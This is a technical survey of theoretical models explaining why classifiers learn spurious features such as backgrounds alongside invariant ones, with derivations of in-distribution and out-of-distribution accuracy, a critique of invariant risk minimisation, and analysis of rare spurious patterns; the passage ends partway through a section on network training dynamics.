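# Theoretical models of malign spurious features: why they are learned together with invariant features, and the effect on out-of-distribution accuracy

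## Invariant and spurious features, and what makes a spurious feature malign

A classifier learns from labelled examples to label new inputs. In most data sets, several features of the input predict the label, and some of them are *spurious*, meaning that their relation to the label changes in data from elsewhere. A feature is *invariant* if that relation stays the same. Since about 2020, theorists have built small mathematical models that contain both kinds of feature and are simple enough that one can prove which kind a trained classifier uses and how often it then errs on new data.

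The usual example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues. The task is to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The shape of the animal is the invariant feature, since a cow on a beach is still shaped like a cow, and the background is the spurious one. Many papers call the invariant feature the "core" or "signal" feature. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, also lists "shortcuts", "dataset biases" and "simplicity bias" among the names for the problem. It describes a medical case in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of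 on signs of the disease.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. In *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) one adjusts the weights W of a model f until the average loss on the N training examples is as small as possible:

L(W) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ · f(xᵢ; W)), with, for instance, ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

The label yᵢ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The product yᵢ · f(xᵢ; W) is the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss shrinks as the margin grows. The loss is the same whether the margin comes from the animal or from the grass.

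A few of the training photographs will show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. These examples, in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label, form the *minority group*, and their fraction of the training set is the *minority share*, λ. The rest are the *majority group*. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the majority group makes up 95 per cent of Waterbirds, a widely used data set of waterbirds and landbirds against water and land backgrounds. A classifier that used only the background would therefore have 95 per cent *in-distribution* (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on new photographs collected in the same way, but it would be wrong on every waterbird photographed on land. This failure shows up in *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on examples in which the background's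 relation to the label has changed, and in *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on the group the classifier is least accurate on.

Formal definitions of a spurious feature are similar but differ in emphasis. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into an invariant part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label differs. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider a set of distributions that the classifier might meet. They define the invariant features as those used by the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over that set, and call the remaining features spurious. Whether a feature is spurious under their definition depends on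 which distributions are in the set. For example, if cows appeared only on grass in every distribution, grass would work as well as shape for identifying them.

### Malign and benign

A spurious feature is *malign* when using it gives lower out-of-distribution accuracy than using the invariant feature alone, and *benign* otherwise. The papers have no settled definition of "malign", and most write "harmful" instead.

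Whether a spurious feature is malign depends on the size and type of the shift, as an example shows (own calculation). Suppose that an animal's shape, often blurred, gives the right label in 75 per cent of photographs, and the background does so in 85 per cent of the training photographs. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses these average rates in a simulation. If the two features err independently, the most accurate rule on the training data follows the background whenever they disagree, so its accuracy equals the background's. At test time, let the link between background and label break with probability p for each photograph. If a broken link means a background drawn at random, the background remains more accurate than the shape until p reaches about 29 per cent. If it means that the background reverses,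 the limit is about 14 per cent. With p at 20 per cent, the same feature is benign under random redrawing and malign under reversal.

Other definitions omit the invariant-only comparison. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), which searches the ImageNet image collection for spurious features, calls one harmful if it makes a classifier predict a class when the object is not in the picture. For instance, one classifier labelled bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for classifiers, adopts that criterion and tests with the correlations reversed. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) counts correlations as spurious only if they raise ID performance and lower OOD performance, so all of its spurious correlations are roughly what this report calls malign. A theorem in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional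 Regression* (2025) gives some support to the ID half of that definition, since it implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition that departs furthest from an accuracy comparison. It defines a spurious feature as harmful to a given model if breaking the feature's correlation with the label in the training data would make the label harder for that model to predict. One of its measures of difficulty is prediction depth, roughly the number of layers a network needs before its answer stops changing. To test the idea, Murali, Puli and colleagues stacked two small images, the upper one spurious and the lower one invariant, and trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) to separate two classes. The upper image matched the label perfectly in training and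 was then blanked out. Accuracy stayed above 98 per cent in all three pairings when the upper image was the harder of the two. When it was the easier, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance, in two pairings. In the remaining pairing, where the easy feature was a white patch on one class, accuracy averaged 69 per cent and varied widely between runs.

So a feature's difficulty predicts a model's reliance on it fairly well, at least where the training set has no minority group. It does not replace the accuracy comparison, because Murali and colleagues' criterion depends only on the training data. An easy background would count as harmful even if the test photographs had hardly changed.

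Under their definition, whether a spurious feature is malign depends on both the feature and the model. In one example, a classifier must sort handwritten digits into even and odd. In training, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test data, the patch appears in either corner at random. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network with a separate weight for each pixel, is sensitive to position, so it learns to predict the label from the patch's location and does badly on the test. A Deep Sets network cuts the image into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results in a way that discards their positions, so the patch's location doesn't affect its predictions.

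### Two ways of writing the data down

Theorists model the cow and camel problem in one of two ways. The simpler uses binary features, each of which agrees with the label with some probability. Nagarajan and colleagues set the invariant feature equal to the label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature to +B or −B, with a sign that matches the label in most training examples. Every example is then one of four points in a plane: cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. Chen and colleagues also let the invariant feature have the wrong sign, which happens in a fraction α of examples, while the spurious feature has the wrong sign in a fraction β. Their data come from several sources, called environments, and the first feature counts as invariant because α is the same in all of them, while β varies.

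One binary feature can be simpler than another. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), the spurious feature is a single input coordinate, which a classifier can read directly. The invariant feature is a relation between two other coordinates, whose signs differ when the label is +1 and match when it is −1. Neither of these two coordinates predicts the label by itself. This is a reasonable simplification of how a background colour differs from the shape of an animal.

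The alternative is to use Gaussian features, in which each feature is a signal plus random noise. With a for the attribute that the background expresses (+1 for grass, −1 for sand), one can write

x_inv = μ_inv · y + noise, x_spu = μ_spu · a + noise,

where a equals y in a fraction 1 − λ of the training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, use this form with both signals fixed at 1 and a different noise level for each feature. In their standard simulation the noise variance is 100 for the invariant feature and 1 for the spurious one, and λ is 0.1. Here a feature can mislead in two separate ways. A cow may stand on sand, so that a itself is wrong, or the noise may be large enough to make grass look like sand. Binary models have only the first.

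*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan et al., 2023) extends the Gaussian form to three classes (cows, camels and dogs) and to many features of both types, such as background and fur. In the training data every spurious feature matches its class perfectly, so there is no minority group. At test time the link between each spurious feature and its class breaks with probability p, and the attribute is then redrawn at random from the three classes. One redraw in three restores the match, so the mismatch rate is two thirds of p.

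A Gaussian model can also vary a feature's scale without changing its signal-to-noise ratio. In the cow-and-camel problem of *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the scale factor for the background is 100 times that for the animal. The factor multiplies signal and noise equally, so it leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, but a model trained with small steps from small initial weights will learn the background sooner.

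### The quantities and their symbols

Most of the results concern five quantities. The signal strengths μ_inv and μ_spu are the sizes of the label-dependent parts of the invariant and spurious features. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the random part, and the signal-to-noise ratio s is signal strength divided by σ. The minority share λ in training and the shift probability p at test time describe how reliable the spurious feature is. The main papers use other names for these quantities.

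| Paper | Signal strength (invariant; spurious) | Noise level σ | Minority share λ | Change at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | 1; B | none in the four-point data | 1 − p | agreement of the spurious feature; full reversal in their digit experiment |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 1; 1 | σ_core; σ_spu | 1 − p_maj | none; they report worst-group error |
| Deng and colleagues | β_c; β_s | σ_p/√d, in separate patches | 1 − α | none; they report worst-group accuracy |
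| Chen and colleagues | 1; 1 | σ_p, in a separate patch | β | β |
| Lin and colleagues | size of μ_v; size of μ_s | σ | 0 | random redraw with probability p |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | coordinates of size 1 | none on the features | λ | none; they report accuracy by group |

The papers use some of the same letters for different quantities. Chen and colleagues use α and β for disagreement rates, whereas Deng and colleagues use α for the majority share and β for signal strength. A large β_s in Deng's model therefore makes the spurious feature attractive to learn, while a large β in Chen's makes it unreliable. λ is the minority share in LaBonte and Muthukumar's paper and the weight of a penalty term in Chen's. p is the training-time agreement rate in Nagarajan's paper, the shift probability in Lin's, and the number of neurons in LaBonte and Muthukumar's.

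Noise is less comparable across papers than the table suggests. In Lin's and Sagawa's models it is added to the features themselves, while in Deng's and Chen's it fills a separate part of the input, a "patch", and leaves the features clean. The linear version of Sagawa's model also has separate noise coordinates, which let the classifier memorise individual training examples.

### Why the failure is puzzling

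If the animal's shape predicts the label only imperfectly, a classifier gains ID accuracy by also using the background, so part of the failure is just what we should expect from ERM. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that many earlier models assume such an imperfect invariant feature, and that others assume a spurious feature that is simpler to learn than the invariant one. They ask what happens when neither assumption holds, so that the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly through a linear rule and the spurious feature sometimes predicts the wrong label.

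On the four-point data set, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. This classifier is the linear rule of fixed weight size whose smallest margin on the training data is as large as possible, and long training by gradient descent leads to it. With weights w_inv and w_spu, a majority example has margin w_inv + B·w_spu and a minority example has margin w_inv − B·w_spu. Any weight on the background lowers one of the two, so the best choice is w_spu = 0, however few cows stand on sand, provided there is at least one. Nagarajan and colleagues then replaced the single invariant coordinate with a rich representation of real handwritten digits, which were still perfectly separable. As they raised the share of training images whose artificial background colour agreed with the label from 50 to 100 per cent, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on images with reversed colours fell progressively.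 Real data must therefore have some property, missing from the four points, that lets the classifier increase its margin by using the background.

Several studies have found that deep networks which fail out of distribution already contain the invariant feature in usable form, so refitting only the last layer restores much of the lost accuracy. Consistent with these findings, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that ERM on a small network learns both features, but learns the spurious one faster. Deng and colleagues (2023) prove that when the spurious signal is much stronger, a small network learns almost nothing of the invariant feature early in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) reach a similar conclusion when the minority share shrinks towards zero. They add that deep feature reweighting, a popular repair, assumes the network has learned both features, and that this assumption still lacks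 a theoretical justification.

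## Two features with noise: how accuracy depends on signal, noise and shift

When the invariant feature is noisy, it is easy to see why a classifier also uses the spurious one, and a model with two features is enough to calculate what that costs. Take again the Gaussian form of the cow-and-camel problem:

x_inv = μ_inv · y + σ_inv · ε₁, x_spu = μ_spu · a + σ_spu · ε₂.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal variables. In training the background always agrees with the label (a = y), so the minority share is zero. At test time the background reverses (a = −y) with probability p for each photograph. Signal and noise affect accuracy only through two ratios, the invariant feature's signal-to-noise ratio s_v = μ_inv/σ_inv and the spurious feature's, s_s = μ_spu/σ_spu. The derivations below are this report's own calculations, except where a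 source is cited.

### The best linear classifier uses both features

A linear classifier computes the score w_inv · x_inv + w_spu · x_spu and predicts its sign. On training data, y times the score has a normal distribution with mean w_inv μ_inv + w_spu μ_spu and variance w_inv² σ_inv² + w_spu² σ_spu². The prediction is right when this product is positive, so

accuracy = Φ(mean / standard deviation),

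where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Now measure each weight in units of its feature's noise, with u_v = w_inv σ_inv and u_s = w_spu σ_spu. The fraction inside Φ becomes

(u_v s_v + u_s s_s) / √(u_v² + u_s²).

This is the length of the vector (s_v, s_s) as seen along the direction (u_v, u_s), and it is largest when the two vectors point the same way (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Hence u_v and u_s must be proportional to s_v and s_s, which means

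w_inv ∝ μ_inv/σ_inv², w_spu ∝ μ_spu/σ_spu².

No non-linear rule does better on this distribution, because the log-odds of y = +1 given both features are 2μ_inv x_inv/σ_inv² + 2μ_spu x_spu/σ_spu², which is linear with the same weights. ERM with the logistic loss and unlimited data also finds these weights, because the logistic loss is smallest when the score equals the log-odds.

Both weights are positive no matter how strong the invariant feature is. Noise in a feature shrinks its weight, but never to zero, because the two features' errors are independent, so each feature provides some evidence that the other lacks.

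Counterexamples in the training data shrink the spurious weight as well. Suppose that the background disagrees with the label in a share λ of the training photographs. Given the label, the mean of x_spu falls to (1 − 2λ)μ_spu in size, and its variance grows to σ_spu² + 4λ(1 − λ)μ_spu². Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule that divides the difference between class means by the variance within classes, then gives the background a weight proportional to

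(1 − 2λ)μ_spu / (σ_spu² + 4λ(1 − λ)μ_spu²).

With s_s = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is 59 per cent of the weight at λ = 0. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves for a similar model that Fisher's rule gives the spurious feature a positive weight whenever the disagreement rate is below one half. A minority group therefore reduces reliance on the spurious feature but does not remove it.

Rescaling a feature doesn't change any prediction here, because its signal-to-noise ratio stays the same and the best weight adjusts to compensate. Max-margin classifiers, however, are sensitive to scale. When the noise is small, each class is a tight cluster, and the widest gap between the two clusters lies along the line joining their centres, so the weights are roughly proportional to μ instead of μ/σ². *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) starts from earlier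 findings that a max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature once its scale is large enough. Whitening transforms the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, which removes the advantage of scale. The paper proves that after whitening, the max-margin coefficients converge to limits that depend mostly on the invariant feature.

### Accuracy before and after the reversal

With the best weights, y times the score has mean s_v² + s_s² on an ordinary example, and its variance is also s_v² + s_s². In-distribution accuracy is therefore

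ID = Φ(√(s_v² + s_s²)).

On a reversed example the background's contribution changes sign. The mean drops to s_v² − s_s², while the variance stays as it was, so accuracy on these examples is Φ((s_v² − s_s²)/√(s_v² + s_s²)). A share p of the test photographs are reversed, which gives

OOD = (1 − p) · Φ(√(s_v² + s_s²)) + p · Φ((s_v² − s_s²)/√(s_v² + s_s²)).

A classifier that ignored the background would have accuracy Φ(s_v) on both kinds of example.

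When s_v = s_s = 1, the invariant feature alone gives an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1 per cent. Adding the background feature raises accuracy to Φ(√2) = 92.1 per cent on data like the training data, a gain of 8 points. On reversed examples the two features cancel and accuracy falls to 50 per cent, a loss of 34 points.

The reversed photographs are in themselves no harder to classify than the others. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyzes this model with unit noise and points out that the smallest possible error is the same in both subgroups, although the best weights are (−μ_spu, μ_inv) for the subgroup with the flipped sign and (μ_spu, μ_inv) for the other. A classifier that could tell which photographs were reversed would therefore lose no accuracy. The loss comes from applying one rule to both subgroups, and the paper's lower bound on the loss grows with the strength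 of the spurious correlation.

### The break-even shift probability

The spurious feature becomes malign when OOD accuracy falls below Φ(s_v). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even shift probability:

p* = [Φ(r) − Φ(s_v)] / [Φ(r) − Φ((s_v² − s_s²)/r)], with r = √(s_v² + s_s²).

The numerator is the accuracy that the background adds when its usual link to the label holds, and the denominator is the gap in accuracy between ordinary and reversed examples. For s_v = s_s = 1 the formula gives 0.080/0.421, or about 0.19, so using the background improves accuracy as long as fewer than about one photograph in five is reversed.

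| s_v | s_s | Invariant feature alone | Both features, ordinary examples | Both features, reversed examples | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 69.1% | 98.0% | 3.4% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 74.9% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 4.1% |
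| 3 | 4 | 99.87% | above 99.99% | 8.1% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 3 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | 91.9% | 0.04% |

The break-even point depends mainly on how good the invariant feature is. With the invariant ratio s_v fixed at 1, quadrupling the spurious ratio lowers the break-even point only from 22.5 to 16.3 per cent, but raising both ratios from 1 to 2 lowers it from 19 to 4 per cent. When the invariant feature is already nearly always right, the spurious feature can add almost nothing, so even a very small chance of reversal makes it malign.

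As s_s grows without bound, the classifier follows the background completely, its OOD accuracy approaches 1 − p, and p* approaches the error rate of the invariant feature, 1 − Φ(s_v). As s_s shrinks towards zero, p* approaches one quarter for any s_v. The value of p* never exceeds one half, because at p = 1/2 the background carries no information about the label.

All these figures are for reversal. Under random redrawing the break-even probability doubles, to about 38 per cent for s_v = s_s = 1.

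The last two rows of the table show that malign features can do very different amounts of damage. With ratios of 4 and 3, the spurious feature is malign from p = 0.04 per cent upwards, yet the classifier still labels 92 per cent of reversed examples correctly. With ratios of 3 and 4, it labels 8 per cent of them correctly, and the benefit of using the background is about 13 fewer errors in every 10,000 ordinary examples.

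### What happens as the noise shrinks

Let both noise levels shrink by the same factor, so that s_v and s_s grow while their ratio stays fixed. The first term of the OOD formula tends to 1 − p, because Φ(√(s_v² + s_s²)) tends to 1. The second depends on the sign of s_v² − s_s². If the invariant ratio is the larger, the argument of Φ grows towards plus infinity and reversed examples come out right. If the spurious ratio is the larger, it goes to minus infinity and they come out wrong. Hence

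OOD → 1 if s_v > s_s, and OOD → 1 − p if s_s > s_v.

When the two features are equally strong, OOD accuracy tends to 1 − p/2. ID accuracy tends to 1 in every case, so two classifiers with equally good ID accuracy can differ by p in OOD accuracy, depending on which feature was slightly stronger.

Noise makes this jump gradual. On a reversed example, y times the score is s_v² − s_s² plus a random part with standard deviation √(s_v² + s_s²). When the ratios are large, the random part rarely changes the sign, so the stronger feature nearly always determines the prediction. When they are moderate, noise often reverses the sign. Suppose the spurious ratio rises from 20 per cent below the invariant ratio to 25 per cent above it. Accuracy on reversed examples then falls from 61 to 36 per cent with s_v = 1, from 80 to 15 per cent with s_v = 3, and from 99.8 per cent to nearly zero with s_v = 10.

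Theorists who assume small noise are working near the jump. For example, in their model of many spurious features, Lin and colleagues assume noise so small that ID accuracy is close to 1 for every classifier they compare, so only OOD accuracy distinguishes the classifiers.

The effect of reducing noise depends on which feature becomes less noisy. In an appendix, Nagarajan and colleagues give the same two-feature example with both signals equal to 1 and remark that the best classifier approaches one that uses only the invariant feature as σ_inv goes to zero. This holds if the background noise stays fixed, because then s_v grows and s_s does not. (They print the weights as 1/σ, but the derivation above gives 1/σ².) If the background noise also shrinks and s_s stays larger than s_v, the classifier still fails on reversed examples, even though the invariant feature alone would be almost perfect.

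In that regime the Gaussian optimum is a poor guide to how trained classifiers behave. It uses the spurious feature to correct a tiny number of examples, perhaps none of which occur in a training set of ordinary size. With s_v = 10, the invariant feature alone misclassifies fewer than one in 10²² examples. Many classifiers can then separate a finite training set, and which one training produces depends on the training method and the scale of the features. The noisy model explains reliance on the background well when shape is ambiguous, as in a blurred or half-hidden animal, but it explains little when shape always determines the label, which is the puzzle Nagarajan and colleagues set out to solve.

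### Why some use of the spurious feature is optimal

Even someone who knows p in advance, and cares only about OOD accuracy, should give the background some weight when p is below one half. Start from the classifier that ignores it, and add a small weight t on the background, in noise units and relative to a weight of 1 on the shape. To first order, OOD accuracy changes by

t · s_s · φ(s_v) · (1 − 2p),

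where φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. The factor φ(s_v) measures how many photographs lie close to the decision boundary. Only there can a small weight change the prediction, and there the background is right with probability 1 − p, which is better than a coin toss. If p is above one half, the sign turns and the best weight is negative.

The argument matters only for noisy invariant features because the density φ(s_v) is 0.24 at s_v = 1 but about 1,800 times smaller at s_v = 4.

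ERM gives the background too much weight. With s_v = s_s = 1, it weights the two features equally because its training data contain no counterexamples. At p = 0.19 its OOD accuracy is 84.1 per cent, the same as for a classifier that ignores the background. A background weight of 0.4 instead of 1 would give 86.7 per cent. Fisher's rule gives a similar weight, 0.38, if 19 per cent of the training examples are counterexamples. In the two-feature model, then, the ideal training set has about the same share of counterexamples as the test set, and a spurious feature is malign in the sense that the classifier overuses it. This excess weight also explains the limit of p = 1/4 for weak spurious features. For small s_s the best weight is (1 − 2p) times ERM's, and ERM does worse than ignoring the background once its weight is more than twice the best one, which happens above p = 1/4.

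The theorem mentioned earlier from *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* shows a similar trade-off, in regression with many input dimensions, between reliance on a spurious correlation and performance on data like the training data. The paper measures reliance by keeping an example's spurious part, swapping its invariant part for an independent one, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For example, a model that still predicts "boat" when only the water is left has a positive covariance.

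### Where the Gaussian set-up comes from

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) introduced the general form of the Gaussian model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* and used it to test a proposed remedy. It generalises earlier models, including the one by Sagawa and colleagues. The label y is +1 with probability η. A vector of invariant features is normally distributed around y · μ_c, with the same μ_c and noise level in every environment. A vector of environmental features is normally distributed around y · μ_e, where μ_e and the noise level may differ between environments. The learner sees some function of the two vectors. The two-feature model above is the case with one feature of each type, one training environment, and a test set that mixes that environment with its mirror image.

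Rosenfeld and colleagues call the non-invariant features "environmental" because the label causes them in their model, and they reserve "spurious" for correlations without a causal link. Their Bayes classifier uses every informative feature, while their *optimal invariant predictor* uses only the invariant ones, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c². In the two-feature model, these have ID accuracy Φ(√(s_v² + s_s²)) and Φ(s_v), respectively.

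As a remedy, they tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed in the 2019 paper that gave the cow-and-camel example. IRM looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The hope is that only invariant features pass this test, since the best weight on a background will vary with the environment. But this can fail because the best weight is proportional to mean over variance. If a learner can combine the environmental features into one number whose mean is the same multiple of its variance in every training environment, the best weight on that number is also the same in all of them, so it passes IRM's test.

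Rosenfeld and colleagues prove when such a combination exists for a linear representation. Each training environment imposes one linear equation on the coefficients, and there are as many coefficients as environmental features. A solution exists if the number of environments, E, is at most the number of environmental features, d_e, and the environments' means are linearly independent. The resulting classifier has lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM selects it. Some solutions use only environmental features and still have lower risk when those features are informative enough. IRM recovers the invariant predictor only when E is larger than d_e. This condition is hard to meet in practice, since a data set of photographs may have thousands of background features and only a handful of environments.

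The non-linear result is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is nearly optimal under IRM's objective and matches the optimal invariant predictor on almost all of the training data, but behaves like ERM on almost every test point from an environment far enough from the training ones. If the environmental correlations reverse at test time, its accuracy is close to zero. The two-feature model gives a rough idea of how strong the spurious feature must be for this to happen. With s_v = 1, ERM's accuracy on reversed examples drops below 2.5 per cent once s_s is above roughly 2.5.

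All these theorems assume unlimited data from each environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed this to study the training objectives without sampling error, so their results do not cover classifiers trained on a finite dataset that they can fit exactly.

Recent papers still use Gaussian features, with different additions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes each attribute by the distance between its two Gaussian clusters and its rate of agreement with the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the invariant feature a signal of 1 and noise of 0.15, so s_v is about 6.7 and the feature classifies the data perfectly. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90 per cent of examples. The paper also adds many pure-noise inputs and finds that linear generative classifiers, which model how the inputs are distributed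 within each class, can be more robust to a shift than discriminative ones, which learn only the boundary. This difference does not follow from the two-feature formulas, because the best linear rule is the same for both kinds of classifier with unlimited data.

### A pattern that marks only a few examples

So far the background has been informative in every training photograph, but in many data sets a misleading detail occurs in only a few. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, cite a face classifier whose training set included an image of Tony Blair against a pink background. The trained classifier gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher likelihood for any picture with a pink background. Yang and colleagues ask how rare such a detail can be before a model ignores it.

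Yang and colleagues change only the spurious feature in their model. Half the training examples are negative, and their spurious coordinates contain only noise around zero. Among the positive examples, a fraction γ carry a fixed pattern of strength μ_spu in those coordinates. They fit a linear regression with squared loss and a penalty on large weights, then test it on ordinary examples and on negative examples with the pattern added.

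Without the penalty, the weights again follow the ratio of mean difference to variance. The pattern shifts the mean of the positive class by γμ_spu, and because some positives have it and others do not, it also adds γ(1 − γ)μ_spu²/2 to the average variance within the classes. Relative to the invariant feature, the weight is

w_spu / w_inv = (σ_inv²/μ_inv) · (γμ_spu/2) / (σ_spu² + γ(1 − γ)μ_spu²/2).

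As γ rises from zero, the weight at first grows in proportion to it. Once γ is well above 2/s_s², the extra variance outweighs the noise, the numerator and denominator grow together, and the weight levels off. If s_s is large, the whole rise takes place very close to γ = 0. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at γ = 0, but the weight rises steeply and continuously, with a jump only in the limit of a noiseless pattern.

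The effect on accuracy follows the same course. For small γ and large s_s, accuracy on negative examples with the pattern is approximately (own calculation)

Φ(s_v − (1/s_v) · γs_s²/(2 + γs_s²)).

It starts at Φ(s_v) and settles near Φ(s_v − 1/s_v). With s_v = 1 and s_s = 20, it is 84 per cent when no training example has the pattern, 82 per cent when 0.05 per cent of the positive class has it, 69 per cent at 0.5 per cent, and 53 per cent at 5 per cent. With s_v = 3, the fall is only from 99.9 to 99.6 per cent. A rare pattern is therefore easy to learn at any s_v but does serious harm only where the invariant feature is weak. (The accuracy formulas in the paper's theorem have a fourth power of the signal strength in the noise term where the derivation requires the square, and the figures here use the square.)

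Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that networks can learn a spurious pattern from very few examples. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (pictures of clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), with 50,000. They chose one target class, added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of its training images, and trained five networks for each setting. The *spurious score* is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1. For the strongest pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, the score was significantly higher with three marked examples than with none in all six combinations of data set and target class. Three images are about 0.05 per cent of a class in MNIST or Fashion.

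The theory gives a reason why so few can be enough. An artificial pattern is identical each time, and if it lies on pixels that are otherwise constant, its noise is zero and s_s is infinite. Consistent with the model, Yang and colleagues also find that networks learn stronger patterns more readily. The correlation between a pattern's size and its average spurious score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion and 0.98 on CIFAR10. But the agreement is only qualitative, because the theorem concerns linear regression with unlimited data, and they say they do not claim it carries over to neural networks.

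Natural details are noisier than artificial ones, and the results for them are weaker. Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of about 56,000 images in 60 classes, each with a context such as autumn, grass or water. They removed every training image with a given context, put back a few from a single class, and fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. They counted how often the network assigned other objects in that context to that class. Ten images, less than 0.02 per cent of the training set, produced a significant effect in five of nine trials. This mixed result is roughly what we would expect if s_s is finite, though nine trials are too few to say more.

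Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed in any of the artificial-pattern experiments; on MNIST it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 per cent across all models. Accuracy on images of other classes with the pattern added fell noticeably once there were about 10 to 100 marked examples. Some of that loss was not due to a learned correlation, since networks that had never seen the pattern also lost accuracy when it covered the image, especially with the strongest patterns. The rise in the spurious score is clearer evidence of a learned correlation, because the score counts only shifts towards the target class.

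The weight formula suggests two remedies, adding noise to the inputs and penalising large weights. In the linear model, added noise lowers both s_s and s_v, and accuracy falls on both kinds of test example. A penalty of strength κ changes the weights as if both noise variances had grown by κ, but it adds no noise to the data. It moves weight from the pattern to the invariant feature when the noise variance of the invariant feature is larger than the total variance along the pattern, σ_spu² + γ(1 − γ)μ_spu²/2 (own calculation). In networks, Yang and colleagues found that both remedies, at a well-chosen strength, reduced the spurious score and improved accuracy on patterned images with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Input noise therefore did better in networks than the linear model predicts. Neither remedy completely prevented the networks from learning the pattern. Clipping the gradients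 reduced reliance on the pattern only when it also lowered test accuracy, and two methods for removing the influence of the marked examples after training were ineffective.

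## When non-linear networks learn the spurious feature at the invariant feature's expense

In ordinary training, a network that learns the spurious feature first may still learn the invariant feature, as Chen and colleagues prove for a small network, or may hardly learn the invariant feature. The outcome depends largely on how a feature's weight grows during training.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

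The size g of a neuron's weight along a feature's direction is small at first, because training starts from small random weights. The growth of g depends on the activation function, which the neuron applies to its weighted input. With a linear activation and fixed output weights, each training step adds about the same amount to g. With the cubic activation z³, the neuron's response to a feature of strength μ is (μg)³. The derivative of this response with respect to g is 3μ³g², so each step adds an amount proportional to g².

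Growth proportional to g itself lies in between. It occurs in two-layer networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), if training adjusts both layers, because the gradient on each layer's weight is proportional to the other layer's weight.

The table compares the three cases (own calculation). Both features start at g = 0.01, and the invariant feature's rate constant, k_inv, is 50 or 90 per cent of the spurious feature's, k_spu. Each entry is the invariant weight when the spurious weight reaches 1.

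| Growth per step | k_inv = 0.5 k_spu | k_inv = 0.9 k_spu |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| proportional to g | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| proportional to g² | 0.020 | 0.092 |

Under the last rule, a weight that starts at g₀ follows g(t) = g₀/(1 − k·g₀·t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1/(k·g₀). By the time the spurious weight diverges, the invariant weight has grown only by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r = k_inv/k_spu. With r = 0.5 it has doubled, however small the initial weights were. Smaller initial weights therefore widen the gap between the two features.

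### Signal strength against group balance

Deng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a small convolutional network. Each input has three patches in random order. One contains the invariant feature, μ_inv·y along a fixed direction, another contains the spurious feature, μ_spu·a along a perpendicular direction, and the third is noise. The network applies every neuron to every patch, cubes the results and sums them.

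Each training example affects the gradient with a *loss weight* of 1/(1 + exp(margin)), which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At the start all loss weights are about one half. Every example then pushes the invariant weight upwards, since the invariant feature always matches the label. The majority examples push the spurious weight upwards, and the minority examples push it down. The rate constants are therefore proportional to

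k_inv ∝ μ_inv³, k_spu ∝ μ_spu³ · (1 − 2λ).

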